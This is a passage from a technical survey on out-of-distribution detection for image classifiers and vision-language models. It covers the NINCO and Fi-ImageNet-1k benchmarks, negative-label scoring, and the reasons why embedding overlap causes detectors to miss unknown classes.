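Pre-training on ImageNet-21k lowered the miss rates substantially, but other large collections did not always help as much. The table gives the mean FPR@95 over the 64 classes and the accuracy on the thousand known classes.

| Network | Pre-training | Accuracy | MSP | Best of 11 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 69.5% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% |
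| ViT-B | CLIP, on images with text | 86.6% | 61.9% | 49.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 84.4% | 64.7% | 58.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.3% | 47.2% | 40.5% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | None | 84.9% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT-300M | 86.8% | 63.2% | 55.7% |

Part of the benefit comes from accuracy. Across the networks in the study, MSP's miss rate falls roughly in a straight line as accuracy on the known classes rises. Accuracy can't explain all of the benefit, because the CLIP version of ViT-B is slightly more accurate than the ImageNet-21k version but misses far more outliers. EfficientNet-B7 also became more accurate after training with the large JFT-300M collection, but its best result on NINCO got slightly worse.

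Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the rest of the benefit to better embeddings. For every network except the JFT-300M version of EfficientNet-B7, the best score uses the embedding directly. On ViT-B, ImageNet-21k pre-training lowers MSP's miss rate by 17.6 points and the Mahalanobis score's miss rate by 32.5 points, from 60.0% to 27.5%.

The benefit of pre-training does not seem to come mainly from having already seen the outliers' classes. Many NINCO classes, including doughnuts, have a counterpart in ImageNet-21k, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial extra benefit for these classes over those without one. For example, the Vision Transformer was pre-trained on a collection with a doughnut class, but after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, its best detector still accepted 84% of the doughnut images.

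### Synthetic unit tests

NINCO comes with 17 sets of 400 synthetic images that any good detector should reject, such as black or white frames, coloured stripes and several kinds of noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues call these sets unit tests and suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. They report the tests separately from the NINCO average because a serious fault on one simple kind of image would barely change the average.

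Black frames are a realistic input, since a camera can fail or something can cover its lens. The pre-trained ConvNeXt accepted every black, white and grey image as a known object when using the Mahalanobis score, but rejected them all when using MSP. The Mahalanobis detector accepted only 2.8% of randomly coloured single-colour images, so testing only random colours would have missed the fault.

Detectors that do well on photographs often fail these tests. The Mahalanobis score, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM (which combines the logits with parts of the embedding that vary little in the training data) each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On the pre-trained Vision Transformer, however, the Mahalanobis score passed all 17 tests. A simpler score, which measures only how closely an embedding's direction matches that of a class mean, failed several tests on seven of the 26 networks.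 On the pre-trained ConvNeXt, it also had a lower mean miss rate on NINCO than the Mahalanobis score, 44.2% against 49.6%.

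## Fi-ImageNet-1k: outliers that human labellers also mistook for known classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed known objects from sets of outliers, while Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for outliers among images labelled as known classes. They started from the ImageNet-1K validation set, whose 50,000 labelled photographs usually serve as the ID test images for ImageNet detectors. Some of these photographs are mislabelled and show no known class. They collected 655 such photographs into a test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k. Every combination of model and detector they tried accepted more than half of these photographs.

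### Where the wrong labels came from

One of the photographs shows a Denison barb, a small striped freshwater fish, but its ImageNet label is "electric ray", a flat-bodied sea fish. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes how such labels were made. An ImageNet label usually came from the search query that had retrieved the image. Crowd workers then saw the image with that label and only had to verify the label, so a worker who didn't know what an electric ray looks like could easily have said yes.

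Volkov and colleagues re-annotated all 50,000 validation images with seven trained annotators. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that 3.8% of the images contain no known class. Annotators who found no known class could choose "None of ImageNet classes", but they were told to prefer "Not sure" if they had any doubt. Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained 2,597 candidates from images with these two answers.

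An image without an assigned class may still show a known class, so Rozumnyi and colleagues checked every candidate again in three stages. Their annotators saw five kinds of evidence beside each image: a description by GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, the original label, the known classes that a vision-language model (VLM) ranked closest to the image, and the known classes that people often confuse with the original label. The barb therefore had to differ from both the classes its photograph resembles and those that people confuse with electric rays.

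1. Two annotators judged each image independently as an outlier, as ID or as ambiguous. To call it an outlier, they had to name the object and find no known object anywhere in the picture.
2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them and all three reviewed the image together. Unless all three agreed, they marked it ambiguous.

| Answer in the re-annotation | Candidates | Confirmed outliers | Contained a known class | Ambiguous |
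|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of ImageNet classes | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Not sure | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

In the first row, the second team found a known class in 42% of the 474 images where the first team had found none, which shows how hard this judgement is. The confirmed outliers make up 1.3% of the validation set, compared with the 3.8% that Volkov and colleagues reported. Adding every ambiguous image would raise the share to only 3.3%.

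The 655 outliers have labels from 522 classes. The annotators flagged 358 as close siblings of the original label, such as another species or a nearly identical instrument. These include a tayra labelled "weasel", a black-footed cat labelled "lynx", a concert tuba labelled "French horn" and a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". The other 297 are not closely related to their label. They include a sky full of clouds labelled "wool", a small waterfall labelled "valley" and a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb".

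### How little a better score recovers

Rozumnyi and colleagues used the same eight classifiers and 21 detectors as on ImageNet-O. Their ID set was the 48,365 validation images left after removing the outliers and the ambiguous images. The table gives FPR@95 for MSP and for the best of the 21 scores on the same network. Relative Mahalanobis++ combines the two variants of the Mahalanobis score described earlier, and NAC scores an image by how its neuron activations compare with those seen in training.

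| Network | MSP | Best score | Difference | Which score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 85.8% | 80.2% | 5.6 | Relative Mahalanobis++ |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0% | 73.3% | 4.7 | NAC |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0% | 69.2% | 8.8 | Relative Mahalanobis++ |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3% | 69.0% | 9.3 | Mahalanobis++ |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1% | 68.7% | 10.4 | ViM |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3% | 67.8% | 9.5 | Relative Mahalanobis++ |
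| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 65.0% | 5.5 | Mahalanobis++ |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 64.4% | 15.8 | Relative Mahalanobis++ |

On average, the best score lowers the miss rate from 78.4% to 69.7%, so it catches about one in nine of the outliers that MSP misses. The gain was larger on NINCO, where switching from MSP to the Mahalanobis score nearly halved the miss rate of a similar Vision Transformer. Changing the network doesn't help much on Fi-ImageNet-1k either. DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, misses as many outliers with MSP as ResNet50 does with its best score.

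Pre-training on a larger collection helped less here than on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues extended the comparison to 30 classifiers, including seven pairs that differ in whether the classifier was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The pre-trained version did better in all seven pairs, but by only 4.7 points on average. None of the 22 additional classifiers got below 64.4%.

All eight main networks have a higher FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on any of the 14 other outlier sets in the comparison. EVA02-L accepts 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k but 16.9% of NINCO. Its next worst result is 48.2%, on ImageNet-1K-OOD, one of the contaminated sets in the NINCO survey. By AUROC, however, Fi-ImageNet-1k (84.2%) and ImageNet-1K-OOD (83.3%) are almost equally hard.

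ID percentile ranks explain the difference. With Relative Mahalanobis++, EVA02-L has an AUROC of 84.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, so the mean rank of the outliers is 15.8%. It accepts 65.0% of them, and the other 35.0% have ranks below 5%. The accepted outliers must therefore have a mean rank between 21.6% and 24.3%. A typical accepted outlier scores lower than three quarters of the ID images, but the usual threshold rejects only the lowest 5%. For ImageNet-1K-OOD, the same calculation gives a mean rank of at least 29% for accepted images. Fewer of these images are accepted, but those that are score higher, as expected if many contain known objects.

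### Adding names for what the image is not

A VLM such as CLIP can label a fish as a Denison barb if someone adds that name to its list, which is harder to do with a classifier whose outputs are fixed. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a detector called NegLabel. It compares the image with the names of the known classes and with a large set of negative names, which belong to no known class.

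Let $h$ be the embedding of the image $x$, $t_1, \dots, t_C$ the embeddings of the known names and $\hat t_1, \dots, \hat t_M$ those of the negative names, all scaled to length 1. The product $h^\top t$ is then the cosine similarity between image and name. The score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the known names:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{h^\top t_c/\tau}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{h^\top t_c/\tau} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{h^\top \hat t_m/\tau}}$$

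The temperature $\tau$ is 0.01. It has to be this small because CLIP's similarities cover a narrow range, typically around 0.3 for an image with a matching text and 0.1 for an image with an unrelated one. Dividing by 0.01 before exponentiating turns a difference of 0.02 into a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

The following similarities are invented. Suppose a photograph of a diesel locomotive has a similarity of 0.28 to "electric locomotive" and 0.25 to "steam locomotive", both known classes, and the other known names are too far away to matter. The VLM version of MSP gives it a confidence of $e^{28}/(e^{28}+e^{25})$, or 95.3%. Now add negative names from a dictionary, the closest of which has a similarity of 0.22. Dividing every term by $e^{28}$ gives

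$$S = \frac{1 + e^{-3}}{1 + e^{-3} + e^{-6}} = \frac{1.0498}{1.0523} = 99.8\%$$

The dictionary names make almost no difference. If the list also includes "diesel locomotive", with a similarity of 0.30, that name adds $e^{2} = 7.389$ to the denominator, and the score drops to 1.0498 / 8.4413, or 12.4%.

The new name also affects ID images. If a real electric locomotive has similarities of 0.30 to its own name, 0.25 to "steam locomotive" and 0.28 to "diesel locomotive", its score falls from almost 100% to 88%. The detector can still separate the two photographs, but an ID image that resembled a diesel locomotive more closely could fall below the threshold.

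### Which names help

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran this experiment on eight VLMs with no ImageNet-specific training. For each VLM, they kept the images, network and known names fixed and changed the negative names. The table shows FPR@95 averaged over all eight, and separately for CLIP-B/16, the weakest, and SigLIP2-g, one of the strongest. The first row gives the best of seven scores that use only the known names, the second uses a separate method called EOE, and the rest use the NegLabel formula.

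| Negative names | Mean of 8 VLMs | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 87.0% | 71.8% |
| 500 outlier categories from a language model (EOE) | 70.2% | 79.7% | 64.6% |
| 5,000 words from WordNet | 74.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 generated sibling names | 58.6% | 73.4% | 51.3% |
| WordNet words and sibling names together | 58.8% | 71.7% | 51.2% |
| The 522 true names of the outliers | 13.8% | 33.6% | 6.0% |

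The WordNet words help little because NegLabel, by Jiang and colleagues, keeps those whose embeddings are farthest from the known names, so that ID images will seldom match a negative name. This works for outliers far from the known classes. On four older outlier sets, including plants, scenery and textures, NegLabel lowered CLIP-B/16's mean FPR@95 from 43.9% to 25.4%. But it will tend to discard "diesel locomotive" because it is so close to "electric locomotive".

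To get the sibling names, Rozumnyi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each known class and asked for 20 categories that a person could easily confuse with it in a photograph. For living things, they asked for species or breeds at the same level of detail. With these names, seven of the eight VLMs missed fewer outliers than the best supervised classifier did.

Adding more sibling names did not help further on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 produced an average of 74 different names per class. The mean FPR@95 levelled off near 59% with 20 to 40 names per class and rose to 60.9% with all of them. On NINCO, the mean FPR@95 kept falling, from 49.9% with five names per class to 40.6% with 60.

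Two other papers describe how extra names can do harm. *NegRefine* (2025) points out that CLIP tends to match images to specific names over general ones. If "daisy" is a known class and the negative names include "oxeye daisy", CLIP may match a photograph of an oxeye daisy to the negative name, and the detector will flag an ID image as an outlier. *ANTS* (2025) finds that the outliers in a given application usually resemble only some of the known classes, and that sibling names for the other classes interfere with detection. It therefore generates names only for the known classes that look most like the suspected outliers.

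The best list also depends on the test set. On the iNaturalist plants, the WordNet words alone give a mean FPR@95 of 1.2%, and the sibling names alone give 40.4%. On NINCO, the combined list does best, with 40.7% against 44.9% for the WordNet words and 50.4% for the sibling names. An operator who doesn't know what kind of outlier to expect has a good reason to use both lists, since adding the WordNet words worsened the result on Fi-ImageNet-1k by only 0.2 points.

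In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that these detectors tolerate ordinary image noise but are very sensitive to prompt wording. In the experiments of Rozumnyi and colleagues, EOE's result varied even between runs of the same request, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 points for the lists of siblings for each class.

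### What the true names show

With the true names on the list, the mean miss rate falls to 13.8%, and five of the eight VLMs miss fewer than 10% of the outliers. The photographs and image embeddings are the same as in the first row of the table, so the embedding of the diesel locomotive must contain the information that separates it from an electric one. The detector fails to use this information when the list has no better name. Similarity alone therefore does not explain the misses for these models. Fort and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR images when they gave CLIP the names of the outlier classes, but their outliers were not selected because human labellers had mistaken them for known classes.

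The figure is a bound, not the performance of a usable detector, because to build the list, Rozumnyi and colleagues had to know what every outlier in the test was. They conclude that the images are solvable with current embeddings and that the limiting factor is whether the list contains the right names.

The 45-point gap between the generated siblings and the true names may come from surplus names as well as missing ones. The generated list has about 19,600 names and the true list has 522, so an ID image is more likely to match a generated name by accident, which lowers ID scores and the threshold with them. Adding the 522 true names to the generated list would separate the two causes. If the miss rate then fell close to 13.8%, missing names would explain nearly all of the gap, whereas a much higher rate would mean that surplus names were a large part of the problem. Distant surplus names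 do only moderate harm, since adding 20,000 WordNet words to the siblings raised the mean miss rate from 58.6% to 62.8%, but surplus names close to the known classes could do more.

Supervised detectors may also miss these outliers because ImageNet's training images contain the same kind of labelling error as its validation images. A classifier trained on barbs labelled "electric ray" would have learned to accept them. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about the training set, so the size of this effect is unknown. It can't be the whole explanation, because the VLMs had no ImageNet-specific training and still missed 77.8% of the outliers when given only the names of the known classes.

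### How much the close siblings contribute

Rozumnyi and colleagues report some VLM results separately for the 358 close siblings and the 297 other outliers. With only the known class names and the VLM version of MSP, the mean miss rate is 83.1% for the siblings and 75.6% for the others. The siblings make up 55% of the images and about 57% of the misses.

Being a close sibling therefore makes an outlier harder to detect, but it can't be the main reason this set is so hard. The same score misses 60.9% of NINCO, about 15 points less than it misses among the outliers here without a close sibling. One likely reason is that a crowd worker accepted a known label for each of them, which suggests that the photograph shares something with that class, such as its texture or setting. Another is that all 655 photographs went through the same collection process as the ID images, so differences in style,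 resolution or camera help a detector less. Both apply to every image in the set, and the results don't show how much each contributes.

Names that reduce misses in one group of outliers can increase them in the other. One of EOE's prompts asks for categories that look like the known classes but belong to different groups, which excludes siblings. It lowered the miss rate for the other outliers from 75.6% to 69.4%, but raised it for the siblings from 83.1% to 94.9%. This is probably because some ID images partly matched the new names, which lowered the threshold. The siblings had no better name on the list, so more of them were accepted as known classes.

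As with the viceroy and the monarch, some operators will not need to tell a diesel locomotive from an electric one.

### Limits of the test

Fi-ImageNet-1k contains only images that human labellers had already mistaken for a known class. Such images are presumably rare among all the unknown objects a camera could record, so EVA02-L's miss rate of 65% on this set does not mean that it would accept 65% of unknown objects in use. However, the selection avoids ImageNet-O's bias against one network, because people made the errors.

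The set is also small, at 655 images, so the margin of error for an FPR@95 is up to 3.9 points on either side. This is precise enough to establish the gap to the other outlier sets but not to rank the leading detectors, because the best two on each network are usually within 3 points of each other. Most of the 522 outlier classes have a single image, so a table of miss rates by class, like the one for NINCO, would be meaningless.

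Some of the 655 confirmed outliers may still contain a known class. The second check overturned many verdicts from the first, and a third might overturn some of the second's. However, such errors can't explain the main result. If 5% of the set contained an overlooked known class, and EVA02-L's detector accepted all of those images, its miss rate on the true outliers would fall from 65% to (65 − 5) / 0.95, or 63.2%. For the rate to fall to the 16.9% of NINCO, 58% of the confirmed outliers would have to contain a known class.

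Leaving out the 980 ambiguous images probably matters more for the VLM results. Two or three people could name each outlier in the set with the help of a search engine and a language model, so these images suit a method that works by supplying the right name. The ambiguous images include blurred pictures and objects that the annotators could not identify, which may have no name to supply.

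## Why a classifier places an unseen class among its known ones

Given the right names, vision-language models separated most of the Fi-ImageNet-1k outliers from the known classes, so their embeddings must have contained the difference. A classifier trained only on its own classes may never learn such a difference. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a flaw in the whole approach that no choice of score can repair. Training rewards features that separate the known classes from one another, so a network can learn to separate cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from a dog. If the features it uses to recognise trucks also occur in dogs, it will classify dogs as trucks.

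The argument applies to both main families of score. Embedding scores such as the Mahalanobis score measure how unusual an input's features are. Output scores such as MSP measure how strongly the network's output favors one known class. An outlier can have ordinary features and be classified with high confidence, while an ID image can have unusual features or several plausible labels.

Detectors still do much better than chance on many outliers. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that they succeed by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. An apple, for example, lacks most features of known classes such as frogs and ships, so its logits are low. By this account, a detector misses any object with enough familiar features, even if it also has new ones. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes detectors as consistently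 making this error on anomalies whose new features the network does not capture.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) formalizes part of the argument in a theorem. Suppose all training images come from one domain, such as one type of scan, and the features that identify the domain are independent of those that identify the class. A representation that keeps everything needed to predict the class, and as little else as possible, then contains no information about the domain. Real networks keep more information than this. Fort and colleagues needed only a few labelled outliers to separate the two CIFAR sets almost perfectly, so their network's embeddings held much more information than it needed to predict the labels.

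### A dog with the same embedding as a cat

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, a tendency of deep classifiers in which the embeddings of each class move towards their mean and the means of $C$ classes spread out evenly in $C-1$ dimensions. Three classes then need only two features, so a network could separate cats, airplanes and trucks by fur and wings.

| | Fur (learned) | Wings (learned) | Long snout (not learned) |
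|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Airplane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog (outlier) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two learned features identify every known class, but they give dogs and cats the same embedding, $z = (1, 0)$. Any score computed from the embedding is a function $g(z)$, which has only one value at each point:

$$S(\text{dog}) = g(1, 0) = S(\text{cat})$$

This is true of MSP, the energy score, the Mahalanobis score and any other score computed from $z$ or the logits, since the logits depend on the image only through $z$. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term feature collapse for cases where outliers are mapped to the same features as known inputs, so their distances to the class means and their estimated densities are also the same.

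Real embeddings vary from image to image, but the argument still works if dogs and cats have the same distribution of embeddings. Every detector then accepts the same share of both. If cats make up a share $\pi$ of the ID images, a detector that rejects 5% of all ID images can reject at most $0.05/\pi$ of the cats, so

$$\text{FPR@95} \ge 1 - \frac{0.05}{\pi}$$

With three equally common classes, any detector must accept at least 85% of the dogs. With a thousand, there is no such minimum because, as with the CIFAR vehicles, a detector could reject every dog by rejecting every cat, and cats would make up only 0.1% of ID images.

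AUROC can also be high despite the overlap. If a score ranks the point (1, 0) below everything else, all airplanes and trucks score above the dogs, and the cats tie with the dogs. The AUROC is then 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 83.3%.

### Overlap in the embedding

Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real images. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, reached 95% accuracy, and tested it with dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. When they plotted the embeddings along their two main directions of variation, the dog embeddings overlapped almost entirely with the cat embeddings.

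This looks like the constructed example, but a low AUROC and a two-dimensional plot can't prove that the embeddings overlap. Suppose a network has 512 features that vary independently with variance 1, and outliers differ from the nearest known class by 3 in one of them. A score that uses only that feature has an AUROC of 98.3%. The Mahalanobis score adds up the squared deviations in all 512 features. The outliers' shift adds 9 to a sum that averages 512 and has a standard deviation of 32, so the AUROC is only about 58%. Balachandran (2026) gives the general reason in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. For Gaussian embeddings with a shared covariance, the score's AUROC depends on how far the outliers' mean has moved, measured in units of the ordinary variation, and not on the direction.

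Li and colleagues separated the two causes in a larger experiment with two ResNets and two Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. The outliers were ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. For each network and outlier set, they measured three AUROCs.

1. $A_{\text{Maha}}$ is the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score.
2. $A_{\text{sel}}$ is its AUROC after they kept only the main directions of variation of the ID images and outliers together. They tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 directions and took the best result.
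3. $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the AUROC of a linear classifier, the Oracle, which they trained on embeddings of both ID images and outliers and tested on new ones.

The error of the Mahalanobis score then splits into three parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{overlap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{sel}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{sel}})}_{\text{other}}$$

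Selecting directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the Vision Transformers, it recovered nearly everything the Oracle could. But the selection requires the outliers, and the best directions for one set of outliers did not suit the others. On the smaller Vision Transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant features using ID data alone, but on the Vision Transformers they improved little on the plain Mahalanobis score or did worse.

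The paper gives no Oracle result for the dogs, so it is unclear whether the ResNet-18's features did not distinguish cats from dogs, or did but the Mahalanobis score obscured the difference.

### Overlap in the outputs

Two images with the same embedding have the same logits, so any overlap in the embeddings also appears in the outputs. The outputs can also overlap when the embeddings don't, because the final layer reduces hundreds of features to one number per class. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights in this layer weaken features that would help tell known objects from unknown ones. Their detector improves on earlier ones by using the features both before and after this weakening.

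Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on the automobiles and trucks of CIFAR-10. The network confidently labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same distribution of confidence as on real trucks. The pictures they show are plainly of dogs, which rules out wrong labels. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for confident errors on new classes that closely resemble known ones. LeNet-5 was confidently wrong about dogs even though a person would not notice a resemblance between dogs and trucks.

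Detectors can also make the opposite error and reject ID images that have several correct labels. A classifier divides its confidence when a photograph shows objects from two known classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images in ImageNet, and output scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%. These images also lower the 95% threshold, so the detector misses more outliers.

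MSP averaged an FPR@95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and the three outlier sets. On ImageNet-OOD, it accepted 77.4% of outliers with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14.

Two of the paper's other examples are weaker. Output scores did no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but many of those show zebras, a known class, so high confidence is often correct. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its FPR@95 on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, was between 95.0% and 95.7%, about what random scores would give. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so its pairs are ID inputs with covariate shift, which a detector of new classes should accept.

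Combining several networks, or averaging over many plausible sets of weights, measures a different uncertainty, which comes from limited training data. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, even though there are still just as many unknown objects in the world. Li and colleagues trained a final layer of this kind to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks and found that outlier detection got worse as they added in-distribution training images.

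### Adding a class for outliers

One remedy is to give the classifier an extra output for "anything else" and train it on sample outliers. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as sample outliers. When tested on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes, the network recognised bottles and cans as outliers but failed to recognise hamsters and mice.

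They explain the pattern by similarity. Using BERT, a language model, they measured how close each test class's name was to the names of the training classes. "Bottle" and "can" are close to the names of the sample outliers, while "hamster" and "mouse" are closer to those of the known classes. Similarity between names is only an indirect measure of similarity between images, but a hamster shares fur and a rounded body with a porcupine and almost nothing with a skyscraper.

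Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive what such a network would learn with ideal training. One minus the probability of the extra class equals

$$p(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{ID})\,p(\text{ID})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})\,p(\text{ID}) + p(x \mid \text{out})\,p(\text{out})}$$

where $p(x \mid \text{out})$ describes the sample outliers. No score can do better if the outliers in use come from the same distribution. A hamster is neither a known object nor a sample outlier, so both densities are close to zero and the formula says almost nothing about it. The network's answer then depends on how it generalises from the four classes it has seen.

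The experiment shows that two sample classes can't represent everything else, but it is a small test of the remedy. A broader sample should leave fewer gaps, and another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, using a large, varied set of photographs as the known outliers. Detection improved on most of the six outlier sets, though not on handwritten digits, which look unlike any of the training photographs. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of known classes with changed conditions, such as blur or a different source.

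### Larger networks and more pre-training

The overlap shrank slowly as networks grew. Li and colleagues repeated the Oracle test on 12 networks, up to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which learned from 142 million images without labels. Even with this network, the Oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5%. The best of six practical scores performed much worse than the Oracle at every network size. Selecting directions closed much of that gap, so irrelevant features remain a problem in large networks.

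In a wider comparison of 54 classifiers, MSP's AUROC rose roughly linearly with accuracy on the known classes. Above about 75% accuracy, results on ImageNet-OOD varied more, and the pre-training data mattered more. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k did much better than others of similar accuracy. Li and colleagues point out that the ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21k, so these networks may have seen the outliers during pre-training. On NINCO, however, pre-training on the outliers' classes made little difference.

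### Models of the images themselves

A generative model learns the distribution of the ID images without using their class labels, so it can represent features that don't separate the classes. A detector could flag images with a low estimated density $p(x)$. Li and colleagues argue that density is again the wrong quantity, because whether $x$ is an outlier also depends on how common such inputs are among the outliers.

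They illustrate this in one dimension. ID values have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers have mean 2 and the same variance. The correct model of the ID data scores values near 0 highest, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A wrong model, centred far to the left, scores smaller values higher and reaches 92.1%, the highest possible for these outliers. But the wrong model does better only because the outliers lie on the right. If their mean is −2, its AUROC drops to 7.9%, while the correct model still gets 85.5%. The correct model is therefore the safer choice when an operator doesn't know where the outliers will be.

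In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove more generally that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which outliers matter. They attribute the failures of actual generative models to inaccurate density estimates. Li and colleagues argue that accurate estimates would not be enough to prevent these failures.

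Two experiments show that a better fit to the in-distribution data can come with worse detection. The first used one Gaussian per ImageNet class to model ResNet-50 embeddings, as the Mahalanobis score does, and gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The fit got worse, but AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. The second trained RealNVP, a model that computes exact densities, on photographs of faces. As the model's fit improved, it detected CIFAR-10 images better at first and later worse.

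A Diffusion Transformer, which learns to remove noise from images, detected iNaturalist outliers fairly well but failed badly on Textures. Although it was trained only on ImageNet, it could often restore noisy texture images accurately, so its error on them was low. These results fit both explanations, because none of the models is known to have learned the true density of images.

### Which errors are irreducible

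Li and colleagues call the Oracle's remaining error irreducible, meaning that no score based on the same features could avoid it. This is strictly true of the confusion between dogs and cats in the constructed example, but the claim needs three qualifications for real networks.

The Oracle is a linear classifier. A curved boundary might separate embeddings that a flat one can't, so the Oracle's error may overestimate the true minimum. Wrong labels also add to the error. If 1.3% of the ID images show no known class, as in the ImageNet validation set, and the Oracle scores them like outliers, it misranks about half the pairs that compare them with outliers. This adds 0.65 points to the error, a small part of the 5% for DINOv2.

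The claim also covers only the final embedding. A network computes this embedding from its earlier layers, so it can lose information about the image but can't gain any. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that certain hidden layers detect outliers better than the final one. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found that a single earlier layer seldom helps, but averaging the scores of several layers can. Averaging lowered the mean FPR@95 over four outlier sets from 45.6% to 29.0% on one version of CLIP, but changed little on supervised Vision Transformers. But they applied the network's own final layer to the earlier features, and a classifier trained on those features might extract more information.

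Finally, retraining the network can change its features. On NINCO, pre-training the same type of Vision Transformer on ImageNet-21k more than halved the Mahalanobis score's miss rate. The images were the same, so limits in the photographs did not cause more than half of the original misses.

Much of the error on fixed features is reducible too. Balachandran, an independent researcher, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The better of two distance scores had an AUROC of 63.5%, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both sets reached 95.3% on the same embeddings. The distance score fell 36.5 points short of 100%, and 31.8 of those points were recoverable without changing the network. Balachandran found smaller gaps in 19 other settings with images, text and documents, mostly between 2 and 10 points for near-OOD outliers.

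Recovering those points requires examples of the outliers, or at least their names, as with the vision-language models. An operator who knows that fur seals will turn up among the sea lions can collect photographs of them and train a classifier to tell the two apart, provided the embedding captures the difference. For an animal nobody anticipated, the operator can't know in advance which features will distinguish it, and a score that weighs all the features may miss it even when the embedding captures the difference.

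## Errors caused by background and image style

A detector can also accept an outlier because of the image's background or style. A network trained on photographs of waterbirds may learn to associate them with water and accept a picture of a boat on a lake as a waterbird. An outlier photographed in the same way as the training images may also be harder to detect than a drawing of the same object.

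### Missed outliers resemble detected ones

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DCAC*, compared outliers that a network assigns to the same known class, some confidently and some not. In a follow-up, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DynProto*, measured the difference class by class. For a known class $c$, let $L_c$ be the low-confidence outliers assigned to it, $H_c$ the high-confidence ones, and $I_c$ the real ID images of that class. With $\text{sim}$ as the similarity between two embeddings, the measurement is

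$$\Delta_c = \underset{u \in L_c,\; v \in H_c}{\text{mean}} \text{sim}(u, v) \;-\; \underset{u \in L_c,\; w \in I_c}{\text{mean}} \text{sim}(u, w)$$

A positive $\Delta_c$ means that the low-confidence outliers look more like the confidently accepted outliers than like real members of the class. $\Delta_c$ was positive on average for both a ResNet-50 and CLIP in the first paper, and for most classes in the second, which used CLIP.

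Wu and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Ordinary classifiers may rely too much on backgrounds that images of a class share, and so accept outliers with similar backgrounds. In VLMs, some outliers that look nothing like a class are unexpectedly close to its name. The similarity measurement does not test either explanation.

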